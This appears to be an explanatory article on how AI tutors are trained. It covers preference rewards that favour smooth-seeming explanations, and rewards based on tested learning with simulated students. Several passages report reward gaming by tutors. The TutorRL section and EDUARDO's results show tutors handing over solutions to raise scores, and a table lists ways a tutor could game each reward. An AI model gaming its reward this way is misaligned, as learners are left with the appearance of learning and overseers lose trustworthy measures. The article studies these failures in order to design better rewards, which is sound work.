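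Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. The measure of that feeling combined several statements, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". Students were also less inclined to want all their physics courses taught actively. An AI teacher trained on their preferences would have learned to favor lectures over active classes.

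The smoothness of the lectures seems to explain much of this. Students who found the instructor more effective felt they had learned more, and once Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for that, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. Interviews showed that students took "effective" to mean mainly clear, organised and smooth. Fifteen of the 17 students interviewed found the active classes disjointed by comparison.

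An earlier experiment by Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) varied only the smoothness of a lecturer's delivery. Students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. According to Deslauriers and colleagues' summary, students expected to remember less from the awkward lecturer but recalled just as much. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues report the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

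In the Harvard classes, students learned less from the method that felt better, as in the invented example. In the study with two lecturers, the choice of lecturer affected how much students felt they had learned, but not how much they learned. Preference training on a feeling like that would make learners more confident without changing their test scores, which is enough to create an illusion of understanding.

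Sometimes students who feel they learned more actually did. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same design and survey with 146 second-year medical students in Texas. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. These students had only a minute or two to discuss each question before the instructor explained the answer, so they had less time to get lost. They had also done team-based learning the year before. Either the short discussions or this experience could explain why they enjoyed the active sessions more, but the study didn't test this.

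Survey data look more like the Harvard result. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based courses. The courses may have differed in other ways, though, and a survey of feelings can't show who learned more.

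Raters may not dislike a mapped analogy as much as the Harvard students disliked struggling with physics. Reading a mapping, such as two more sentences about oil and vinegar, is much less demanding than a 90-minute class of difficult problems and may not frustrate anyone.

### What people choose in explanations

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested preference training on explanations fairly directly, although the task was making decisions rather than learning science. They showed people short social media posts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Each post came with a few hints from a language model about what to look for, such as informal words or neatly balanced phrases.

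The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hints, fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, and used it to train the language model Qwen 3.6. As intended, people then preferred the new hints to hints from commercial models 62.2% of the time. But people who used the new hints classified only 54.3% of posts correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Training the same model on whether people's decisions were right brought accuracy to 63.7%.

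Unlike in the invented example, accuracy did not fall. People got about 50% right with no hints and 51% with hints from Qwen before either kind of training, so training on preferences may have helped slightly. Only 97 people used the preference-trained hints, and the website did not run all the conditions at the same time, so small differences mean little. The gap of more than nine points between the two kinds of training is harder to attribute to these limitations.

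The raters' choices suggest why they helped so little. In some pairs of hints about AI-written posts, one hint pointed towards AI and the other towards a human author. Raters chose the correct hint 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. A reward model can't learn from choices like these which hints mislead people.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when people knew they were about to use the text. Their 126 participants solved maths and trivia questions with step-by-step plans from language models. For each question, they said which of two plans they thought would help them more, then received one at random. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions. Six reward models did about as badly, choosing the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

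Only about seven people, on average, followed each plan, so Balepur and colleagues could not always tell which plan was better. That uncertainty pulls the percentages towards 50%, and even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%. But it doesn't explain why people were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had wanted, a comparison that draws on thousands of attempts.

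One maths question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given her total points over 15 games and her free throws and two-pointers per game. Most people preferred a plan that worked with totals and divided at the end to one that worked game by game, perhaps because it was more familiar. Only 30% of those who followed the totals plan were right on their first try, compared with everyone who followed the game-by-game plan. An everyday analogy has the same kind of appeal because it starts from something the reader already knows.

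Raters' preferences about length are less consistent. Shu and colleagues' raters chose the longer hint 58.7% of the time when it was more than 50 words longer, but showed little preference when the difference was smaller. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations of recommendations got higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.46) and language models (0.51). But Balepur and colleagues' participants preferred plans with fewer steps, possibly because they expected to have to carry them out. Answer B's mapping makes it longer than answer A, so raters' preferences about length would affect which one they favour.

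People can also rate an explanation highly when its content is wrong. In the recommender study, the explanations they rated highest could not have accurately described either the user's preferences or the system, although the top few conditions had similar ratings. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to a kind of explanation produced independently of the AI's reasoning. Explanations that were better at convincing people an answer was correct also made them worse at noticing wrong answers.

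The closest study to analogies is about keyword mnemonics, which tie an unfamiliar word to a familiar one that sounds like it. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) collected 2,684 preferences between pairs of mnemonics from 45 students over three months. The mnemonics students thought would help them learn were not always the ones that did. The paper treats liking and learning as equally valuable goals, which is reasonable, since students may not use a mnemonic they dislike. But an analogy should help students work something out, not only remember a word.

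The claim that raters reward analogies that only feel clear is an inference, because none of these studies asked people to choose between a bare analogy and a mapped one, or between explanations with and without an analogy. It is fairly plausible that raters reward analogies in general. Griffin and colleagues' students expected to understand geology better when a single statement came with an everyday comparison, and a rater who goes by that feeling would probably choose the answer with the analogy.

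It is less clear that raters would choose a bare analogy over a mapped one. In Wiley and colleagues' second experiment, mapped analogies raised test scores, but students' judgments of their understanding stayed about the same. If raters are equally unaware of what a mapping adds, they should split about evenly between A and B, and training would make bare analogies neither more nor less common. The 70% in the example would need another cause, such as impatience with the extra sentences.

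### Expert raters and teaching rubrics

Developers could choose their raters more carefully and tell them what good teaching looks like. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) built a reward model along these lines for tutors that respond to students' maths mistakes. They developed explicit standards for teaching, although their four raters were graduates in language technology or computer science, not teachers.

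After a first round of comparisons, the raters discussed their choices and agreed on how to rank the criteria for a good answer. Factual correctness came first, followed by identifying the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the underlying misconception, and not giving away the final answer. Clarity and coherence came last. A rater who follows this ranking will not reward an answer just because it reads smoothly.

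In one conversation, a student calculated 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. Raters compared a reply reminding the student to multiply before adding with one that read "Great try! What was your first step?" Petukhova and Kochmar had already scored each reply using existing annotations of eight qualities, such as whether it located the mistake. The first scored 4.55 and the second 3.30, but the raters preferred the second because it got the student to do some of the thinking.

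To get more training data, Petukhova and Kochmar had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite tutors' replies to make them better or worse in one respect. Their best reward model had only half a billion parameters, but it predicted the raters' preference in 74% of 414 pairs. A much larger general reward model reached 64%, another that received a written description of good tutoring reached 68%, and an earlier reward model for tutors reached 69%. The 74% may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because it was the best of several results from different mixtures of training data, some as low as 67% on the same pairs.

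This improves on asking people which answer they like. With a similar rubric for analogies, raters could check that each part of the source has a counterpart and that the explanation covers where the comparison fails. Developers could then produce pairs of answers that differ only in the mapping, to train the reward model to score better mappings higher.

But the 74% measures agreement with raters. The student who answered 99 never saw the two new replies and took no test, so nobody knows which reply would have taught more. A question about the first step might have led the student to find the mistake, or the student might have said "9 plus 2" without learning anything.

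Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that raters pick the reply that teaches more 80% of the time, the reward model matches their choice 74% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The reward model then picks the reply that teaches more in 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 64%, of cases. If the raters were right only 52% of the time, like Balepur and colleagues' participants on maths questions, the figure would be 51%. Even a reward model that always matched the raters' choices would pick the better reply only as often as they do.

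The most important number is therefore how often experts recognise the better explanation, and their expertise may make this harder for them. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students who knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned. But an expert rater isn't learning anything from the explanation, so they have to imagine how a beginner would understand it. The comparison with water pipes seems fine to someone who already understands parallel resistors.

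A language model that stands in for the rater has the same problem. Shu and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 act as a participant, using the original hints from the commercial models. It classified 76.4% of the posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people given the same hints. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text. If so, its accuracy is little evidence of whether the hints would help anyone who can't.

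Warning raters that smooth explanations can mislead them might help a little. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes presenting the Harvard results and explaining why active classes can feel worse than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt more positive about how effective active learning was. But they had also had a whole semester to see how they were doing, which may account for some of the change. Their answers also don't show that they could tell which of two explanations teaches more.

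*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations of the best strategy for finding a fault in an electric circuit with as few tests as possible. Two language models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the explanations. Both models and o3-mini then scored them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Experts checked the top quarter for errors and chose which ones to use.

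In the trial, 144 people practised on circuits with feedback. Some also got the chosen explanations from the models, others got short ones written by experts, and the rest got none. Everyone then worked on new problems with circuits, blocked water pipes and sorted lists, which all call for the same strategy. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on any of them. In a later analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, the short expert explanations helped with circuits, but the models' explanations did not.

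The trial had 40 to 62 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and the analysis of the stronger learners was exploratory. The model judges used the experts' short explanations as reference answers, so they weren't choosing between those and the longer ones. Ai and colleagues think the models' explanations were too wordy for the task. The experts who approved those explanations had put technical correctness first, so the trial doesn't show how well they would have predicted which explanation people would learn from.

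## How training could reward analogies that transfer

Shu and colleagues found that a model gave much more useful hints when they trained it on whether people made correct decisions instead of on which hints people preferred. A developer could similarly train an AI tutor by testing learners after each explanation and rewarding the tutor for their scores. The reward for an analogy would then depend on what learners could do with it, not on how clear it felt.

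Training this way would take more students than any school could supply, so developers use simulated ones. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) describes a typical training run with 25,600 tutoring conversations, each followed by 16 attempts at a test question, all within about half a day. Nearly all the experiments in this section concern AI tutoring in general, mostly in maths, and few involved human learners. Only one tested analogies, and it used language models as students.

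### Rewarding a correct next answer

A simple sign of progress is that the student answers the tutor's next question correctly. *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to train a small language model as a maths tutor. At each point in a set of tutoring conversations, the researchers collected several possible replies from human tutors and language models. One model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o scored the replies against teaching principles such as identifying the student's mistake and withholding the final answer. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained the tutor to favour replies with higher totals.

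The predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the human tutors'. For example, one student had to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 for half a dozen. The human tutor reminded the student that the strawberries had cost money and said to try again, and the predicted chance was 33%. The trained tutor suggested first finding the cost of half a dozen, then asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance after that reply was 84%, but a student can divide 50 by 2 without knowing what profit is.

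Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised the predictions mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. Good human tutors do this too, so the change may well help students. But this part of the reward can be just as high for a step that is merely easy as for a useful one, and a tutor can draw plenty of easy questions from an analogy. After comparing magma to oil in vinegar, a tutor could ask whether the oil or the vinegar ends up on top. Almost any learner would get this right without thinking about magma.

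We don't know whether anyone would learn more from this tutor. GPT-3.5 played the students in the conversations, and no real student used the trained tutor. Two volunteers ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and on average preferred the trained tutor's. However, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.06, so they barely agreed with each other.

### Retesting the same problem

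Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, based the reward on a whole conversation. In their method, TutorRL, a tutor discusses a maths problem with a simulated student, who then attempts the same problem several times with the conversation still visible. The reward is

share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, 0 otherwise)

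The judges are language models that check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. The developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty.

| λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

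Without a penalty for doing so, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, because a student who can read the solution can repeat it. A larger penalty mostly prevented this but also lowered the measured benefit. The developer therefore has to decide how much apparent learning to give up without knowing how much of it was real. Shao and colleagues' students also had the analogy in front of them during the test, so training a tutor on scores like theirs would similarly reward putting answers in its explanations.

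Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned. Their study also included no real students.

### Testing a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues published EDUARDO, a method that changes the test so that telling the student the answer no longer raises the score. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite maths problems with new numbers or a new story, keeping the method of solution the same. In one original, the student must find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The variant uses 34,034, and the answer is 50, so a student who has only memorised 53 gets no credit. Gemini then solved each variant again without access to its earlier answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. They also rejected variants that were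 too easy or that differed too much in difficulty from the original. The dataset has 8,671 pairs of problems.

The simulated student is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Training changes only the tutor. The student has no instructions to act confused, so its mistakes are real. Before tutoring, it attempts the variant 16 times, and the share of correct attempts is its pre-test score. It then discusses the original problem with the tutor. The tutor can send up to 11 messages and has to work out the solution itself.

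For the post-test, the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". The student attempts the variant another 16 times and can read only what it wrote itself. A frozen model has no other memory of the conversation, so its own messages contain everything it has "learned". If its score has risen, the gain is

gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

This expresses the improvement as a share of what the student still had to learn. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 both count as 0.5. If the score falls, the reward is post − pre, which is negative.

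The conversation must also pass two checks by another language model. For the first, the tutor must say nothing false and leave no student mistake uncorrected. For the second, the tutor must not give away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has attempted anything. If the conversation fails either check, the tutor gets a reward of −0.2, however much the student improved. Positive gains also shrink when the tutor's messages or its hidden reasoning are too long.

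Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor with one part missing at a time to find out what each part contributed. The last column of the table shows how often a separate reward model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Version | Gain on new problems | Handed over the solution | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
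| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% figure is unreliable because 40% of that version's conversations hit a length limit and over a quarter of the tutor's messages were empty. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The gain is practically the same in every row, including the one where the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Hiding the tutor's words doesn't always hide the solution, because the student can copy it into its own message, which stays visible. During development, the researchers found tutors stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. Testing the student on a new problem gives the tutor little reason to reveal the solution, but the gates are needed to give it a reason to stop.

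The simulated gain is also a poor guide to which tutor is better. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. The tutors that Macina and colleagues consider competent all produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts at a similar problem, whatever the tutor says.

The largest EDUARDO tutor did well on tutoring benchmarks. On one set of maths conversations, the reward model preferred its replies to the human teacher's 89% of the time, compared with 82% before training and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On another set, which came from real students, training lowered the figure from 84% to 82%. In simulated conversations, the tutor scored 0.96 for supporting the student step by step, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.83, and 0.44 for rigour, just behind Claude's 0.48. When the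 prompt included the scoring criteria, Claude's rigour score rose to 0.92 and the EDUARDO tutor's to 0.67. Language models made all of these judgments based on how good the tutoring looked, and no person took a test.

Training also removed support fading, in which good tutors gradually withdraw their help and let students work alone. The trained tutor never asked students to work independently. Each training conversation covered a single problem, but the benefits of working independently appear over several, so the tutor was never rewarded for them. It would not be rewarded for an analogy that only becomes useful in next week's lesson either.

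Instead, the tutor's requests for justification rose from 9% to 22% of its moves, while its explanations fell from 19% to 4%. As Macina and colleagues point out, the tutor could have used other moves that don't give away the solution, such as offering analogies. But these maths problems rarely need an analogy, so the result is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a tutor explaining volcanoes.

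### A transfer reward for analogies

Applying this method to analogies is an inference from the work on maths. Suppose students answer 25% of new questions about magma correctly before a lesson. If an analogy raises this to 30%, the tutor's reward is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. If a different analogy raises it to 55%, the reward is 0.40. The reward doesn't depend on which analogy the students would have preferred.

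With 16 attempts per test, a score near 0.30 typically varies by about 0.11 by chance, which is more than the improvement from the weaker analogy. Training would have to average over many conversations to reward such a small gain reliably.

Hiding the tutor's words during the test would affect analogies more than maths. A simulated student that reads "magma rises like oil above vinegar" and replies "OK, I see" has nothing to use in the test, whereas a person would at least remember the analogy. The tutor would earn a reward only if the student wrote down something useful, such as "magma rises while it is less dense than the rock around it". This would encourage tutors to have learners state the conclusion without the analogy, as Glynn's teaching guide recommends. But the tutor would earn nothing for a good analogy that a person would have understood without writing anything down.

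The gates would need changing too. A student can often work out the next step of a maths problem, but a beginner can't work out unaided why density matters, so the tutor has to state some of what it is teaching. A more suitable rule would forbid the tutor from answering the test questions or close copies of them. The check for false statements could stay, although it would probably miss omissions like the one in the immune response analogy. EDUARDO's length allowance of 150 tokens (roughly 110 words) per message leaves room for a short mapping but would discourage a long one.

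A test right after the lesson also can't detect everything that goes wrong with analogies. A developer could add other components to the reward, but each would give the tutor a new way to earn reward without improving the student's understanding.

| Part of the reward | Failure it addresses | How a tutor could game it |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, with the explanation hidden | The analogy feels clear but doesn't help the learner work anything out | Rehearse questions very similar to the test, or have the learner write out an all-purpose answer |
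| Questions at the analogy's limits | The learner carries over something false from the source | Recite a list of exceptions, or choose a source whose limits the test doesn't cover |
| A delayed test | The learner soon forgets the idea or stops applying it | Give the learner notes to consult, or put off weak learners so that they never take the test |
| A penalty for misplaced confidence | The learner feels surer than they should | Tell learners to give the same cautious rating every time |
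| Checks for false statements and given-away answers | The tutor misinforms the learner or does the work for them | Suggest a false idea through the source without stating it |

Questions that test the limits of an analogy need a separate score, because a good average can hide a misconception. Suppose, hypothetically, that students start at 0.25 on both ordinary circuit questions and questions about parallel resistors. One analogy raises the ordinary score to 0.55 but lowers the other to 0.10, because students now picture resistors as obstacles in a pipe. These changes are worth 0.40 and −0.15, an average of 0.125. A second analogy raises the scores to 0.45 and 0.40, which is worth 0.27 and 0.20, an average of about 0.23. The second analogy's average is nearly twice as high, although the first would have done better on a test with only ordinary questions.

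The tutor chooses the analogy, so nobody can prepare limit questions for every one it might use. A fixed set of questions for each topic, based on known misconceptions, would be harder to avoid. For circuits, the set could cover parallel resistors, a cut wire, and whether as much current leaves a bulb as enters it, whichever analogy the learner had read.

The delayed test matters because the benefit of an analogy can disappear quickly. In one of Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments, the advantage of comparing two stories was gone after half an hour. A frozen language model can use the same text equally well a week later, so the delayed test requires people, or simulated students that forget as people do.

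For the confidence penalty, let c be how sure the learner is that an answer is right, from 0 to 1, and let o be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

(c − o)²

A learner who is 90% sure gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a learner who is right with probability p, the average penalty is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when c equals p. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says 90% has an average penalty of 0.33. Always saying 60% would lower it to 0.24.

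Because of the p(1 − p) term, a tutor could reduce the penalty by leaving learners ignorant but aware of their ignorance. A learner who gets everything wrong and expects to has a penalty of zero, while one who is right half the time and accurately reports 50% confidence has a penalty of 0.25. To prevent this, the developer has to give the penalty a small enough weight. If the reward is the gain minus w times the average penalty, any w below 1 is enough for learners whose confidence matches their ability, because additional correct answers then always increase the gain by more than they increase the weighted penalty.

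Telling every learner to say they are 60% confident would remove overconfidence in a group that averages 60% correct, but the learners still wouldn't know which topics to revise. The penalty gives the tutor some incentive to do better, because the average penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.01 if learners said 90% when they were right and 10% when they were wrong.

### What simulated students get wrong

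These rewards are useful only if the simulated student learns from analogies, and is misled by them, roughly like a person. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with middle school pupils who had discussed maths problems online with human tutors. At each point in a conversation, the simulator wrote the pupil's next message. When the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction to act like a student made the same error only 2% of the time. The best model trained on real conversations did so 8% of the time.

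This is a strict standard, since the same pupil might make a different slip on another day. But when the researchers trained that model further to match the pupils on seven measures at once, it improved on most of them while its score for reproducing errors fell to 6%. For analogies, the errors may matter most. If a simulated student never pictures a resistor as an obstacle in a pipe, the water analogy will seem harmless and the tutor will have no reason to correct it.

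EDUARDO's simulated student makes genuine errors, but because it is a language model, it might lose track of a long calculation for reasons that have nothing to do with how a child thinks. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that language models lack human working memory, emotions and the misconceptions that children develop. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation's validity depends on specifying what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes.

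Another problem is that simulated students already know school science. In 2024, Siyu Yuan and colleagues, some of whom later worked on the Shanghai classroom study, tested analogies on simulated students in a task called SCUA. "Teacher" models wrote analogies for scientific concepts, and "student" models used them to answer questions. The teachers' analogies improved the students' answers, but so did analogies the student models wrote themselves. A model can't get new facts from its own analogy, so the analogy may have helped it use knowledge that a beginner wouldn't have.

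In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated students more realistic by training them on real students' records. They first trained a model on records from many students in a subject, then adapted copies of it to individual students, 60 in all. They scored each copy on fidelity (how well it reproduces the student's own responses) and responsiveness (how often it moves to the correct response after a tutor's guidance).

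| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Fidelity improved greatly in chess but only slightly in the other subjects. The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues compared the simulated students' responses with the correct ones rather than with what real students did after the same guidance. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance for the training records, so the real students had never seen it.

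A simulated student that always accepted the tutor's correction would score 1 for responsiveness. Real learners often read a correct explanation, feel they understand it, and still get the next question wrong. A simulator trained to accept every correction won't behave like this, so it would probably make weak analogies look better than they are.

Yang and colleagues also used their simulator to train a chess tutor. Competitive players judged 90.5% of its replies free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor without this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They rated its guidance 3.31 out of 5, compared with 2.99 and 3.08 for the other two. However, the tutor's reward also included checks on whether it described the board correctly and followed the intended teaching style. The other two tutors had no such checks, so the simulated student may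 explain only part of the improvement. The players only rated the advice, so we don't know whether it would improve anyone's chess.

None of this work tested whether simulated students feel falsely confident. A language model can output a confidence rating, but there is no particular reason to expect a mention of salad dressing to raise its rating for a statement about magma. If it doesn't, the confidence penalty would not train the tutor to avoid creating an illusion of understanding. Researchers could check by giving simulated students Griffin and colleagues' geology statements with and without analogies. Real students' ratings were about half a point higher with analogies, so realistic simulated students' ratings should rise by a similar amount.

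Even a perfect simulated student would need a test that measures understanding. EDUARDO's variants use the same solution method as the original problem, so a student who has written "find the prime factors, then add them" can solve a new one without understanding why the method works. Such near transfer is weak evidence that a student understands a concept. Changing only the two densities in a question about magma would have the same weakness. A better question would change the situation, for instance by asking why a hot-air balloon stops rising at a certain height.

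### Training on real learners' results

A tutor that improves with simulated students may not improve with real ones. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses one of 20 teaching instructions for a chatbot according to the subject. With simulated students, it scored 0.694 for teaching quality, compared with 0.647 for the instruction already in use. They then tested it with 359 Dutch high school students, updating it regularly with data from their conversations. Over the whole trial it scored 0.565, compared with 0.569 for the existing instruction, and there was no statistically significant gain in learning. Even with real students, the reward the system learned from was GPT-5-mini's rating of the teaching.

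Some of the researchers behind the Turkish maths experiment had more success when they adapted the practice problems instead of the explanations. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools and analyses results from 770 students. All the students had the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm estimated what they knew from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot, then chose the difficulty of the next problem. The others got a fixed sequence of problems.

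On a final written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than students without it. Beginners gained 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with and without the sequence completed about the same number of problems, and Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra time and effort that students with the sequence put into them.

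This is good evidence that an algorithm can use real students' behaviour to improve what they can later do alone. However, the algorithm chose problems to raise its own estimate of each student's mastery. The exam score was not its reward, but showed afterwards that this approach had worked. Because both groups had the same chatbot, the trial can't show how to train a tutor to explain better.

Few studies collect the data needed to reward tutors for analogies that transfer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, ten measured whether people learned, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention by the reviewers' strict criterion. Many of the others studied components such as simulated students and were not designed to measure learning.

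Meanwhile, developers still train tutors on judgments of their conversations. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), the reward is a language model's score for five qualities of a conversation, such as whether it stimulates curiosity. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a tutor trained on real teaching conversations, with human feedback planned next. If that feedback consists of preferences, it could again reward explanations that only feel clear. *TACT* (2026) reports that 50 learners rated a newly trained English tutor higher than the model it was based on, but also calls for training centred on what learners take up from the conversation.

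Developers could test analogies on both simulated and real learners. Simulated students could help filter out the weakest analogies, and a tutor with many users could then randomly assign the remaining ones to people who agree to take a short test later. With one question per person, developers would need about 390 people per analogy to reliably distinguish one that leads 55% of them to the right answer from one that leads 45% to it. That is far too many for every step of training but realistic for comparing a few explanations of a common topic. Developers could also use the results to check whether simulated students rank analogies in the same order as people do. If they don't, developers should fix the simulated students before using them to train the tutor any further.
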